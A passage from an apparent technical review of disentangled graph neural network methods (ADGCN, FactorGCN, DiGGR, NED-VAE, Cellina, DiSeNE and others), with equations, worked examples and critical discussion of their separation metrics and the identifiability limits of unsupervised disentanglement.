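An ablation of LGD-GCN on the citation networks suggests that the second loss accounted for less than half of the improvement. LGD-GCN also joins nodes with similar blocks and passes messages along these new edges. On Cora, accuracy was 81.9% without either loss or the new edges, and 83.0% with the first loss. Adding the second loss raised it to 83.6%, while adding the new edges instead raised it to 84.4%. With all three, it was 84.9%. On Pubmed, the second loss made almost no difference.

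Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Graph Disentanglement*, separated the distributions with a discriminator, a second network trained alongside the first. Their method, ADGCN, compares each node's block before and after it takes in information from neighbours. One branch of the discriminator tries to tell the two versions apart, and the projections learn to make this difficult. The other branch identifies the channel from which a block came, and both networks learn to make this easy. The total loss is

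$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda(L_{\text{adv}}+\eta L_{\text{channel}})$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ comes from the first branch and $L_{\text{channel}}$ from the second. ADGCN also lets a neighbour matter for several reasons at once, whereas DisenGCN divides a fixed total among the channels.

Separate distributions do not guarantee separate factors. Suppose each block has one coordinate, and a node with the value $s$ for some property has $10+s$ in the first block and $-10+s$ in the second. If $s$ is small, the blocks are easy to tell apart, but both hold exactly the same information.

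Zheng and colleagues' main measurement has this weakness too. For each pair of channels, they averaged the cosine between a block from the first and a block from the second over all pairs of nodes in Cora. ADGCN scored lower than DisenGCN, which they took as evidence of weaker correlation. But since the blocks have length 1, this average equals the dot product of the two channels' mean vectors. It measures whether the channels point in different directions on average, not whether they describe different things. Cora also has no known latent factors to compare the channels with.

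ADGCN did improve the clusters. On Cora, k-means clusters of its node embeddings had an NMI of 62.3 with the topics, compared with 59.2 for IPGDN, 58.4 for DisenGCN and 51.7 for a GCN. But the networks learned from some of the topic labels, so the clusters could match the topics better even if ADGCN had not separated the factors behind the edges.

### Factor graphs with known answers

IPGDN, LGD-GCN and ADGCN all address node tasks. FactorGCN, from Yang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Factorizable Graph Convolutional Networks*, can classify whole graphs and comes with a more direct test of separation. Instead of sorting each node's neighbours, it makes several copies of the whole graph, called factor graphs, and gives every edge a weight in each one:

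$$E_{ij}^{(e)}=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\Psi_e(h_i,h_j)\big)}$$

Here $\Psi_e$ is a small learned function for factor graph $e$, and $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors of the two nodes the edge connects. The weights for different factors don't have to add up to 1, so one edge can represent both a friendship and a shared home city. The network passes messages separately in each factor graph, then concatenates the results into a node embedding with one block per factor.

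Without a further constraint, the factor graphs might all be similar. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a discriminator to identify the number of a factor graph from its edge weights. The auxiliary objective is its cross-entropy loss:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda L_{\text{disc}},\qquad L_{\text{disc}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log G_i[e_i]$$

where $G_i[e_i]$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct number $e_i$ of factor graph $i$. With four factors, random guessing gives a loss of 1.39. All the factor graphs start with the same node features, so the discriminator has to rely on the edges. The main network and the discriminator both benefit from a low loss, unlike in the adversarial part of ADGCN.

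This loss rewards factor graphs that are easy to recognise, which is a weaker requirement than representing separate factors. If every edge had a weight of 0.9 in the first factor graph and 0.5 in the second, the discriminator could tell them apart easily, even though both had the same structure.

For the synthetic test, Yang and colleagues took four known graphs, such as a tree or a house-like shape, and merged two of them on the same 15 nodes to make each example. The network had to predict which two were present. They then compared its factor graphs with the original graphs in two ways:

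- The edit distance counts the edges that one would have to add or remove to turn a factor graph into the original. Yang and colleagues first kept just enough of the strongest edges to match the original's edge count, then paired factor graphs with originals to give the lowest distance.
- The consistency score is the average share of examples in which an original pairs with its most frequent partner. It is 1 if, for example, the tree always pairs with factor graph 2.

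They ran a similar test on ZINC, a dataset of molecules, where the task is to predict a numerical property. They hid the chemical bond types during training and used them as the known factors.

| Dataset and measure | GAT | DisenGCN | FactorGCN | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic: F1 score | 0.923 | 0.904 | 0.995 | 0.250 |
| Synthetic: edit distance | 12.59 | 10.54 | 10.59 | 32.09 |
| Synthetic: consistency | 0.288 | 0.367 | 0.532 | 0.315 |
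| ZINC: prediction error | 0.479 | 0.538 | 0.366 | – |
| ZINC: edit distance | 15.46 | 14.14 | 12.72 | – |
| ZINC: consistency | 0.309 | 0.342 | 0.441 | – |

On the synthetic graphs, FactorGCN recovered the edges no better than DisenGCN. Because the factor graph and the original have the same number of edges, there is a wrong edge for every missing one, so a distance of 10.6 means about five missing edges and five wrong ones. The procedure also uses the true number of edges, which would be unknown in practice.

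FactorGCN's advantage was in consistency, which matters more for interpretation because nobody can name a block whose meaning changes from graph to graph. But its consistency score of 0.532 is only about a third of the way from the random score to 1. FactorGCN's F1 score of 0.995 therefore did not depend on each block having a fixed meaning. A GCN, which doesn't separate factors, reached an F1 score of 0.947, and a simple network that used only each node's list of neighbours reached 0.940.

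The discriminator's contribution is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues reported that removing it worsened both classification and separation. But when they added it to a GAT, the edit distance on the synthetic graphs barely changed, from 12.59 to 12.35, and consistency fell slightly, from 0.288 to 0.274. It may help only when combined with FactorGCN's independent edge weights. FactorGCN's lead in classification also depended on the number of factors. With six factors instead of four, its F1 score was 0.813, against 0.809 for the simple network.

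On ZINC, FactorGCN's prediction error was almost the same as the 0.363 of a network that was given the bond types. The low consistency suggests that FactorGCN did not reach this error by giving each bond type its own block. It may have inferred the useful information from the atoms, or found other relations that were more helpful for the task. Every bond in ZINC has exactly one type, so the dataset can't be used to test whether FactorGCN detects several relations between the same two nodes.

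Yang and colleagues also tested FactorGCN on three standard graph-classification datasets and reported that it matched or beat other graph networks. On MUTAG, it was 89.9% accurate, compared with 89.4% for a GIN and 85.6% for a GCN. An older method, PATCHYSAN, reached 92.6%. Accuracy varied by about 6 points between test splits, so the half-point difference between FactorGCN and the GIN means little. These datasets have no known factor graphs, so the researchers measured only accuracy.

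### Factors in a masked autoencoder

A masked autoencoder learns without class labels by hiding the features of some nodes and reconstructing them from the rest of the graph. Hu, Duan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Disentangled Generative Graph Representation Learning* that hiding nodes at random mixes up the factors behind a graph. Their method, DiGGR, first divides the graph by factor, then hides and reconstructs nodes within each part.

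DiGGR gives each node $u$ a non-negative affiliation $z_{uk}$ with each factor $k$. The probability of an edge between two nodes is

$$P(A_{uv}=1)=1-\exp\Big(-\sum_k\gamma_k z_{uk}z_{vk}\Big)$$

where $\gamma_k$ is the overall strength of the factor. Suppose there are two factors of strength 1, and two nodes have affiliations of (2, 0.1) and (1.5, 0.2). The products are 3.00 and 0.02, so the nodes have a 95% chance of being connected, almost entirely because of the first factor.

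The affiliations then determine each node's group, which is that of the factor that accounts for most of its connections. They also determine each edge's weight in every factor's version of the graph, through a softmax over the products $\gamma_kz_{uk}z_{vk}$. In the example, 95% of the edge's weight goes to the first factor.

The total loss, with the signs set so that lower is better throughout, is

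$$L=\lambda_dL_{\text{factor}}+\lambda_gL_{\text{graph}}+\lambda_zL_z$$

$$L_z=-\mathbb E_q[\log p(A\mid Z)]+\sum_u\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_u)\,\|\,p(z_u)\big)$$

The first two terms measure how well the network reconstructs hidden node features, within the factors and in the whole graph. The third rewards affiliations $Z$ that explain the edges $A$, and penalises differences between their estimated distribution $q$ and a prior $p$. The prior is a Gamma distribution concentrated near zero, which encourages each node to have strong affiliations with only a few factors. According to a well-known impossibility result, unlabelled data cannot determine latent factors without assumptions of this kind. None of the three terms directly penalises overlap between factors.

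For graph classification, Hu and colleagues pooled the node embeddings and trained a separate classifier on the resulting graph embeddings. DiGGR was 0.2 to 3.4 points more accurate than GraphMAE, an ordinary masked autoencoder, on all seven datasets, but it did not consistently beat other methods that separate factors. DGCL, which learns by comparing altered copies of graphs, was more accurate than DiGGR by 3.4 points on MUTAG, 0.7 on NCI1 and 3.6 on Reddit-Binary.

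To test whether the probabilistic module mattered, Hu and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary softmax that assigns nodes to factors. They measured the overlap between the groups of nodes with NMI, so lower values are better here, unlike in the comparisons with paper topics. The NMI values below run from 0 to 1, and the changes in accuracy are in percentage points relative to GraphMAE.

| Dataset | NMI, softmax | NMI, DiGGR | Accuracy change, softmax | Accuracy change, DiGGR |
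|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLAB | 1.00 | 0.35 | −3.00 | +3.44 |
| IMDB-M | 0.94 | 0.24 | −0.11 | +3.14 |
| IMDB-B | 1.00 | 0.82 | −0.80 | +2.16 |
| PROTEINS | 0.60 | 0.76 | −2.15 | +2.10 |
| NCI1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | −0.45 | +0.83 |
| MUTAG | 1.00 | 0.90 | −2.02 | +0.53 |

Hu and colleagues wrote that the softmax version's factors overlapped almost completely and that DiGGR reduced NMI to roughly a third. That is accurate for COLLAB, and the reduction was larger on IMDB-M. But on MUTAG, NMI fell only from 1.00 to 0.90, and on PROTEINS and NCI1 it was higher with the probabilistic module than without it.

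They also concluded that better separation led to larger gains in accuracy. Across datasets, DiGGR's gains were larger where its NMI was lower. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and the comparison within each dataset doesn't support a simple link. On PROTEINS, the softmax version had less overlap than DiGGR but was over 4 points less accurate. The probabilistic module clearly improved accuracy on all six datasets, but reduced overlap can't be the only reason.

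NMI is also an awkward measure of overlap because it is high whenever membership of one group predicts membership of the other. This is true of two identical groups, but also of two groups that share no nodes but together contain all of them. If Hu and colleagues calculated NMI from lists of members, a value near 1 could mean either complete overlap or none.

Comparing the learned groups with random ones gives better evidence that the learned groups are useful. When Hu and colleagues assigned nodes to groups at random and left the rest of DiGGR unchanged, its accuracy on IMDB-B fell from 77.7% to 75.7%, almost the same as GraphMAE's 75.5%. So nearly all of DiGGR's advantage over GraphMAE on this dataset came from how it grouped the nodes, though the comparison doesn't show what the groups represent.

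The DiGGR evaluation came closest to comparing factors with something known in its MUTAG experiment, where the NMI between the factor groups and the seven atom types was 0.55 (higher is better). But the atom types are also the network's input features, so a moderate match is not strong evidence that DiGGR recovered anything hidden.

The other evidence of separation comes from Cora, a node-classification dataset. A plot of correlations among the 512 coordinates showed a clearer block pattern for DiGGR than for GraphMAE. Hu and colleagues also used SEPIN, a score based on how much information each coordinate holds that the others don't. For the ten best coordinates, DiGGR scored 0.00294 and GraphMAE 0.00258. Over all coordinates, the scores were 0.00071 and 0.00067, a small difference. Neither measurement shows whether the graph embeddings are separated in the same way.

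Separating factors also affected graph and node classification differently. On IMDB-B, training only the factor-based part gave an accuracy of 77.4%, compared with 74.8% for only the whole-graph part. On Cora, the factor-based part was less accurate, at 83.1% compared with 84.0%. Hu and colleagues suggested that pooling already supplies information about the whole graph, which node classification has to get from elsewhere. Accuracy was also fairly insensitive to the number of factors, with a standard deviation of only 0.58 points on MUTAG as the number varied from 1 to 16. Since a single factor means no separation, good accuracy is not a reliable sign that a network has separated anything.

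### Newer methods and other meanings of disentanglement

Researchers have recently used the word "disentangled" for several different goals. *Causality-Driven Disentangled Representation Learning in Multiplex Graphs* (Nasiri, Aviyente and Thanou, 2026) studies graphs whose relations are already known. These multiplex graphs have several layers with the same nodes but different edges. For example, one layer might show the physical connections between brain regions and another which regions are active together. The paper's method, CaDeM, gives each node a common embedding for what the layers share and a private embedding for what is specific to each layer.

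CaDeM has three losses. The first pulls the common embeddings $C_\ell$ from all the layers towards a shared matrix $S$:

$$L_{\text{match}}=\sum_{\ell}\|C_\ell-S\|_F^2$$

The second requires a classifier to identify the layer from the private embeddings, after sum pooling. The third repeats this task after combining the private embedding of one graph with the common embedding of another:

$$L_{\text{causal}}=-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}y_i^{\top}\log\psi(h_{P_i}\oplus h_{C_j})$$

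Here $N$ is the number of graphs, including sampled parts of each layer, and $y_i$ denotes the layer of graph $i$. The vectors $h_{P_i}$ and $h_{C_j}$ are the pooled private and common embeddings, $\oplus$ combines them, and $\psi$ is the classifier. Because the common embedding comes from an arbitrary graph, the classifier learns not to rely on it.

Because the layer is known, separation can be tested by predicting the layer from the common embeddings alone. Nasiri and colleagues observed that these predictions approached equal probabilities during training, as they should if the common embeddings contain no layer-specific information. Leakage in the opposite direction is harder to exclude, because a private embedding could contain a complete copy of the common one without increasing any of the three losses. Their theoretical guarantee of separation assumes a particular model of how the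 data arise. They tested CaDeM on node-level and graph-level tasks and reported the best F1 scores among the methods they compared.

GOMKCN, from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Graph Representation Based on Substructure-Aware Graph Optimal Matching Kernel Convolutional Networks*, gives each coordinate its own meaning instead of each block. The network learns a set of small graphs, called filters, and compares them with the surroundings of every node:

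$$z_u=\big[\kappa(G_u,\gamma_1),\ \kappa(G_u,\gamma_2),\ \dots,\ \kappa(G_u,\gamma_T)\big]$$

Here $G_u$ is the subgraph around node $u$, $\gamma_t$ is a filter, and $\kappa$ measures how similar the two are by finding the best match between their parts. Older graph kernels often add up the similarities between all pairs of parts, which can make two graphs look alike even when their parts don't correspond. A researcher can draw each filter to see what its coordinate measures, much as one can with GIP's prototypes.

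Wang and colleagues call this representation disentangled by definition. But two filters may become similar, and their coordinates will then rise and fall together. Even filters that differ may share a ring or a branch, so their coordinates need not be independent.

*Boundary Embedding Shaping with Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Graph Structural Disentanglement* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents BES, a method meant to separate the information that determines a node's class from irrelevant information about its neighbours. BES selects training nodes that lie near the boundary between two classes and whose nearest neighbours in the latent space mostly have other labels. An auxiliary objective then pulls these nodes towards others of the same class and pushes them away from the rest. Adding BES to a GCN improved node classification by an average of 3.3%. Chen and colleagues also tested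 it on link prediction, but not on graph classification.

They proved that minimising a loss of this kind can isolate the class-determining factors from everything else. The proof assumes that two nodes paired for having the same label also have identical values for these factors. If any two nodes of a class can form a pair, the factors must be the same throughout the class, so a network that recovered only those factors would recover only the label. The node embedding clusters would then only repeat the labels, as in complete neural collapse.

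## Whether separated factors can be identified and interpreted

A loss that makes the coordinates of an embedding independent might still not give any of them a recognisable meaning. Mixtures of independent factors can be as independent as the factors themselves, and nobody can tell from unlabelled data which are the original factors. Researchers have therefore tried to identify the factors in graphs with extra information: known parameters, partial labels, or a subgraph for each coordinate. All three improved some measure of separation, but there is little evidence that people can interpret the resulting coordinates, and none was tested on a graph classifier.

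### Two independent mixtures

Suppose a molecule's size $a$ and share of oxygen $b$ are independent, and that both follow a standard normal distribution after rescaling. An embedding $(a,b)$ gives each factor its own axis. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives

$$u=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

Both new coordinates have a variance of 1, and their covariance is $(\mathrm{Var}(a)-\mathrm{Var}(b))/2=0$. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so $u$ and $v$ are independent, just as $a$ and $b$ are. But each depends equally on size and oxygen, so if $a$ increases by 1, both $u$ and $v$ increase by 0.71.

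A plot of the molecules shows the same round cloud before and after the rotation, and an independence penalty such as HSIC is zero at any angle. A linear probe could still recover both factors, but a person who inspected $u$ or $v$ alone would see a mixture of the two.

### The impossibility theorem

This example relies on the symmetry of the normal distribution, but the problem is more general. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, considered two or more independent factors $z$ with a density $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$. They proved that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which

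$$P(z\le u)=P(f(z)\le u)\ \text{ for all } u,\qquad \frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq0\ \text{ almost everywhere, for all } i,j$$

The first condition means that $f$ leaves the distribution of the factors unchanged. The second means that every new factor depends on every old one. For two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, one such function converts each to a standard normal variable, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and converts the results back to values between 0 and 1. These steps take the point (0.84, 0.50) to (1, 0), then to (0.71, 0.71), and then to (0.76, 0.76).

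The observed data could therefore have come from $z$ or $f(z)$, and a representation that separates the factors in one mixes those in the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinite unlabelled data would not show which set of factors generated the data.

The theorem applies to methods that must work for any data-generating process. A particular network might still learn the right factors on a particular dataset, but this requires suitable assumptions about both the network and the data. The theorem also assumes independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent ones.

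They then tested how well six existing methods for encouraging separation worked in practice, training more than 12,000 variational autoencoders on seven image datasets. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which turns each input into a probability distribution over embeddings, and a decoder, which reconstructs the input from a sample of that distribution. Its loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty for departing from a fixed prior, usually a normal distribution with independent coordinates. They ran each method with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds.

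On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in separation scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the seed. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good runs. Settings chosen on one dataset matched or beat random settings on another in only 59.3% of trials, even when the same separation score was used on both.

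The penalties made the sampled coordinates less correlated. But researchers normally use the mean of the encoder's distribution as the embedding, and for most methods the coordinates of this mean became more correlated as the penalty increased.

In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) extended the study to over 14,000 models and found that separation scores did not always agree. These were all image models, so the percentages may not carry over to graphs, but they are a good reason to distrust a separation result from a single training run.

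### Information that can identify the factors

In the example of size and oxygen, several kinds of extra information would reveal the original axes.

- **Labels for the factors.** If we know the size of some molecules, we can fit a regression to find the direction that represents it.
- **Interventions.** If a chemist changes a molecule's size but not its share of oxygen, the embedding moves only in the direction for size. Pairs of observations that differ in a few factors provide weaker information of the same kind.
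- **Several environments.** Suppose a second collection of molecules has a variance of 4 for $a$ and still 1 for $b$. The covariance of $u$ and $v$ is now 1.5, while $a$ and $b$ remain independent. No other pair of perpendicular axes is independent in both collections.
- **Non-Gaussian sources.** If $a$ and $b$ are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the molecules fill a square. When $u$ has its maximum value of 1.41, $v$ must be 0, so the turned coordinates are no longer independent. Independent component analysis uses this to recover factors from linear mixtures, up to their order and scale, provided at most one factor is normal.

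The last condition isn't enough if the mixing can be non-linear, as the function that takes (0.84, 0.50) to (0.76, 0.76) shows. The other three then need more data or stronger assumptions. For example, a few labels may be enough to find a straight direction but not to trace a curve.

A class label identifies a factor only if the class depends on that factor alone. If molecules are mutagenic when two factors $a$ and $b$ satisfy $a+b>0$, the classification loss encourages the network to represent the sum $a+b$, but not to separate $a$ from $b$. The label also doesn't determine how the network represents anything that doesn't affect the class.

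Grid-House has a similar ambiguity. Swapping "grid" and "house" would leave every label unchanged, so the labels can't determine which coordinate should represent grids. A single coordinate for the number of different motifs would be enough to classify every graph.

### Correlated factors

If the real factors are correlated, an independence penalty can favour the wrong coordinates. For example, lengthening a molecule's carbon chain increases its weight and usually makes it more soluble in fat. Suppose weight $w$ and fat solubility $f$ are jointly normal, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.6.

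| Coordinates | Covariance | Squared-covariance penalty | What the coordinates mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ and $f$ | 0.6 | 0.36 | Weight; fat solubility |
| $(w+f)/\sqrt2$ and $(w-f)/\sqrt2$ | 0 | 0 | Two mixtures |
| $w$ and $f-0.6w$ | 0 | 0 | Weight; fat solubility beyond what the weight predicts |

The penalty rules out the coordinates a chemist would probably want. The third pair is still interpretable, but reading a molecule's fat solubility now requires both coordinates. Labels don't remove this conflict. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) argues that correlated factors cannot occupy independent parts of an embedding even with full supervision. It proposes requiring independence only after conditioning on the correlated attributes.

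Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, proved a related result for generative models whose prior has independent coordinates. If the true factors are correlated, under certain smoothness assumptions the model can match the data distribution perfectly only if its coordinates mix the factors. A model with one coordinate per factor would also generate combinations absent from the data, such as very heavy molecules with very low fat solubility.

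They also trained 4,260 image models. In one dataset, they correlated an object's size with the viewing angle. A score for how hard it was to separate these two factors rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.38 with the strongest correlation, while the median for other pairs stayed at about 0.09. The effect was smaller in two other datasets. When the correlation was strong, one coordinate typically tracked size and angle increasing together, and another tracked deviations from that pattern, much like the two mixtures in the table. Standard separation scores, averaged over all the factors, did not reveal the problem.

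Adjusting the trained models with just 100 labelled images lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor often separated the factors perfectly, even though the pairs came from correlated data.

Other methods don't require the properties themselves to be independent. *Multi-objective Deep Data Generation with Correlated Property Control* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) keeps the latent coordinates independent but lets several properties share them. Its network, CorrVAE, learns a table of zeros and ones showing which coordinates contribute to which properties. For example, molecular weight and solubility could share one coordinate and each have another of its own. A user can see from the table how the properties are connected, but there is no longer one coordinate per property.

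*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) drops the independence penalty and rewards factors that the model can recombine into valid images. Its score on DCI, which measures whether each coordinate is important for only one factor, fell only from 0.84 with uncorrelated factors to about 0.80 with correlated ones, over three seeds. However, *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) shows that a coordinate that mixes strongly dependent factors can still appear to follow just one of them, so high scores should be interpreted cautiously when factors are correlated.

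### Graphs with known parameters

The simplest way to check what a coordinate represents is to generate graphs from known parameters. Stoehr, Yilmaz and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Interpretable Generative Parameters of Random and Real-World Graphs*, trained a variational autoencoder on 10,000 Erdős-Rényi graphs, in which every pair of the $n$ nodes has the same probability $p$ of being joined. Of the four coordinates in the graph embedding, one mainly followed $n$, one mainly followed $p$, and two were unused. The mutual information gap, which measures how much more information the best coordinate carries about a parameter than the second best, was 0.62 out of 1. However, an extra part of the network learned to predict $n$ and $p$ from the embedding, so the experiment did not test whether the parameters would separate without labels.

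Guo, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Deep Graph Generation with Node-edge Co-disentanglement*, used a network structure that encourages separation. Their model, NED-VAE, has three groups of coordinates: $z_f$ for node features $F$, $z_e$ for edges $E$, and $z_g$ for patterns that involve both. The loss is

$$L=-\mathbb E\big[\log p(F\mid z_f,z_g)+\log p(E\mid z_e,z_g)\big]+\beta\,(\mathrm{KL}_f+\mathrm{KL}_e+\mathrm{KL}_g)$$

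where each KL term measures how far one group's distribution departs from a standard normal prior. The encoder for $z_f$ receives only node features, and the decoder for edges never receives $z_f$, so $z_f$ can't directly control the edges. But $z_g$ receives everything and influences everything, so it could also absorb factors that belong in the other groups. The standard normal prior does not prevent rotations within a group either.

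Guo and colleagues tested NED-VAE on Erdős-Rényi graphs, Watts-Strogatz graphs (rings with some edges rewired at random) and simulated protein folding. The first score in the table is the accuracy of a linear classifier that identifies which factor was held constant in a batch of graphs. The second is DCI, for which 1 is best.

| Dataset | Accuracy, GraphVAE | Accuracy, NED-VAE | DCI, GraphVAE | DCI, NED-VAE |
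|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős-Rényi | 79.2% | 97.2% | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Watts-Strogatz | 73.1% | 100.0% | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Protein | 54.0% | 63.4% | 0.20 | 0.31 |

GraphVAE is an older model with one undivided embedding. A version of NED-VAE with a single encoder scored almost the same as GraphVAE, which suggests the separate encoders caused the improvement.

On Watts-Strogatz graphs, NED-VAE had a perfect score on the measure that uses a classifier to identify which factor is held constant, but a very poor score on DCI, which is calculated from the weights of linear predictors. This can happen because the classifier doesn't need each coordinate to represent a single factor. Suppose the coordinates are $2a+b$ and $a+2b$. If $a$ is constant, the second coordinate varies twice as much as the first, and if $b$ is constant, the first varies twice as much as the second. The classifier can therefore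 always identify the constant factor, although both coordinates mix the two factors and DCI would be only 0.08.

The synthetic factors also don't fit the three groups neatly. In the Erdős-Rényi data, the edge probability affects a node feature as well as the edges, though it is meant to be an edge-only factor, because that feature is the node's degree plus ten times a second factor. The second factor affects only this node feature, though it is meant to affect both nodes and edges.

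Guo and colleagues also varied one coordinate at a time and drew the generated graphs, which can reveal changes beyond the intended factor. For the Watts-Strogatz graphs, they reported that all their models separated at least two of the three factors. However, they varied the coordinates from 0 to 10. Under the standard normal prior, a coordinate exceeds 3 only about once in 740 draws, so most of this range was far from typical values. They did not report error bars or repeat runs with different seeds.

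### Partial labels in tissue graphs

Nobody knows all the factors behind a cell's gene activity in real tissue, but biologists can often label the cell's type and the region it came from. Moeed, Schrod and colleagues (2026), in *Querying Counterfactuals on Tissue Graphs with Supervised Disentanglement*, used these labels to train a model called Cellina. In its graph, each node is a cell with gene counts as features, and edges connect nearby cells. Cellina gives each cell two blocks of 64 coordinates. The block $z$ is computed from the cell's own genes and is meant to represent its identity, while $s$ is computed from its neighbours and is meant to represent their influence.

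The training loss is

$$L=L_{\text{VAE}}+\alpha_{\text{clf}}L_{\text{clf}}-\alpha_{\text{adv}}L_{\text{adv}}$$

The second term trains $z$ to predict the cell type. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the error of a discriminator that tries to predict the region from $z$, and the minus sign means the encoder is trained to increase that error. FactorGCN does the opposite and trains the network to lower the discriminator's error. A variant, Cellina-GAT, uses graph attention for $s$ and adds a loss that makes neighbouring cells similar in $s$ and pushes cells from different regions apart.

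The ablations varied the weight of one loss at a time on a single slide of colorectal cancer, with five seeds per setting. Moeed and colleagues then fitted linear probes to the frozen blocks. These are the approximate F1 scores without each loss and at its normal weight:

| Loss | Property and block | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | Region, from $z$ | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Discriminator | Cell type, from $z$ | 0.66 | 0.60 |
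| Neighbour similarity | Region, from $s$ | 0.49 | 0.56 |

The discriminator removed some information about region from $z$, but also some about cell type. Moeed and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between the two, because the mix of cell types partly defines a region. With much higher weights, the F1 score for cell type fell to 0.24. The cell-type loss made cell type easier to read from $z$ and region harder. Training $s$ to predict the region directly did not help, so Moeed and colleagues left that loss out.

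The usefulness of the separation was tested by predicting how gene activity in healthy cells would change if they had the neighbours of tumour cells. The correlation between predicted and observed changes was 0.86 for Cellina, 0.71 for Cellina without its two label-based losses, and 0.68 for the best competing method. The labels made less difference in mouse brain tissue, where the correlation was 0.84 with those losses and 0.81 without them, and a competing method reached 0.82.

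A third dataset contained real interventions, in which researchers had disabled specific genes in cancer cells. Moeed and colleagues predicted the response of neighbouring immune cells, after subtracting the average response to all the disabled genes. The correlation was 0.33 for Cellina and 0.40 for Cellina-GAT. When they replaced the gene activity of the immune cells' neighbours with that of randomly drawn cancer cells, Cellina's correlation fell to 0.00. This is good evidence that Cellina's predictions depended on which gene was disabled, but the test changed the neighbours' gene activity rather than one coordinate of $s$.

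Clustering $s$ within the tumour region also revealed groups finer than the region labels. The researchers analysed two of these groups and found different signalling activity, in line with earlier findings about the same tissue. An expert could interpret these groups, which came from clustering one block, through known sets of genes. This does not mean the individual coordinates can be interpreted, because the labels determine which block should hold a property but do not fix the axes within it. Moeed and colleagues state that Cellina has no formal guarantee of recovering the true factors.

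### One subgraph for each coordinate

Instead of using labels, Piaggesi, Panisson and Khosla (2024), in *Disentangled and Self-Explainable Node Representation Learning*, linked every coordinate of a node embedding to a part of the graph. Their method, DiSeNE, predicts an edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ from the dot product of their embeddings. The contribution of coordinate $d$ is

$$\phi_d(u,v)=h_d(u)\,h_d(v)-m_d$$

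where $h_d(u)$ is node $u$'s value in coordinate $d$, and $m_d$ is the average of the same product over all the edges in the graph. The edges with a positive contribution form the coordinate's explanation subgraph. The total loss is

$$L=L_{\text{walk}}+\sum_{d,l}\big[\cos(F_d,F_l)-\delta_{dl}\big]+\lambda\Big(1-\frac{H}{\log K}\Big)$$

$L_{\text{walk}}$ makes nodes similar if they often occur together on random walks. Column $F_d$ adds up each node's contributions in subgraph $d$, so the second term penalizes overlap between subgraphs ($\delta_{dl}$ is 1 if $d=l$ and 0 otherwise). $H$ is the entropy of the $K$ coordinates' shares of the total activity, and the last term prevents coordinates from becoming empty.

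For example, this can rule out a rotation in a graph of two triangles joined by an edge. Suppose the nodes of one triangle have embedding (1, 0) and the nodes of the other have (0, 1). Each coordinate's subgraph is then one triangle. Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the embeddings to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which leaves every dot product and therefore $L_{\text{walk}}$ unchanged. But the first coordinate's subgraph now contains both triangles, and the second's is empty. The values of the first coordinate also sum to zero, so the entropy term rises from 0 to its maximum of $\lambda$.

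To measure interpretability, Piaggesi and colleagues compared each subgraph with known or assumed communities and took the best F1 score, which they call comprehensibility. With a graph convolutional encoder, DiSeNE averaged 0.83 on Cora and 0.97 on a Facebook network, compared with 0.57 and 0.84 for the best competing methods. On a protein network, it scored 0.52, while a competitor scored 0.57. The researchers also checked whether the subgraphs were small, whether correlated coordinates had overlapping subgraphs, and whether a node's value reflected its distance from the subgraph.

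Plausibility measures whether the coordinates a classifier relied on match the right structure. On random graphs with 32 planted cliques (groups of ten nodes all joined to each other), DiSeNE's plausibility score for node classification was about 0.8, while the best competitor's was below 0.4. Every result was an average of five runs.

These scores measure agreement with communities, which the loss encourages, so they are only indirect evidence that people would understand the coordinates. As with the modularity loss, a community is not a concept. If two distant cliques have separate coordinates, neither coordinate represents cliques in general. DiSeNE's only inputs in these experiments were node identities, so the trained network could not be applied to new graphs, which a graph classifier must handle.

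### What a convincing test would include

A convincing test would start with graphs whose factors are known, including some correlated ones, and measure each latent coordinate against every factor. Researchers would then change one coordinate, decode the result and check that only one factor changes. *Interpretable Molecular Graph Generation via Monotonic Constraints* (2022) does part of this by showing that molecular weight rises steadily with one coordinate, but other properties may also change with that coordinate. A graph classifier has no decoder, so changing a coordinate would show only how the class scores change. Researchers could instead add or remove a motif in the input and record which coordinates of the graph embedding change.

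Researchers would repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds and check that the same factors reappear, even if their order changes. People who had not seen the labels would then describe what each coordinate represents and use their descriptions to predict that coordinate's value for new graphs.

| Test | NED-VAE | Cellina | DiSeNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known factors | Mixed: good on one synthetic dataset, contradictory on another | Partial: labels for cell type and region only | Passed for planted cliques, but not for recurring motifs |
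| Change to one coordinate | Partial: judged from drawings | Not tested: changed neighbours instead | Not tested |
| Repeated seeds | Not reported | Partial: stable scores, but coordinates not matched | Partial: stable scores, but coordinates not matched |
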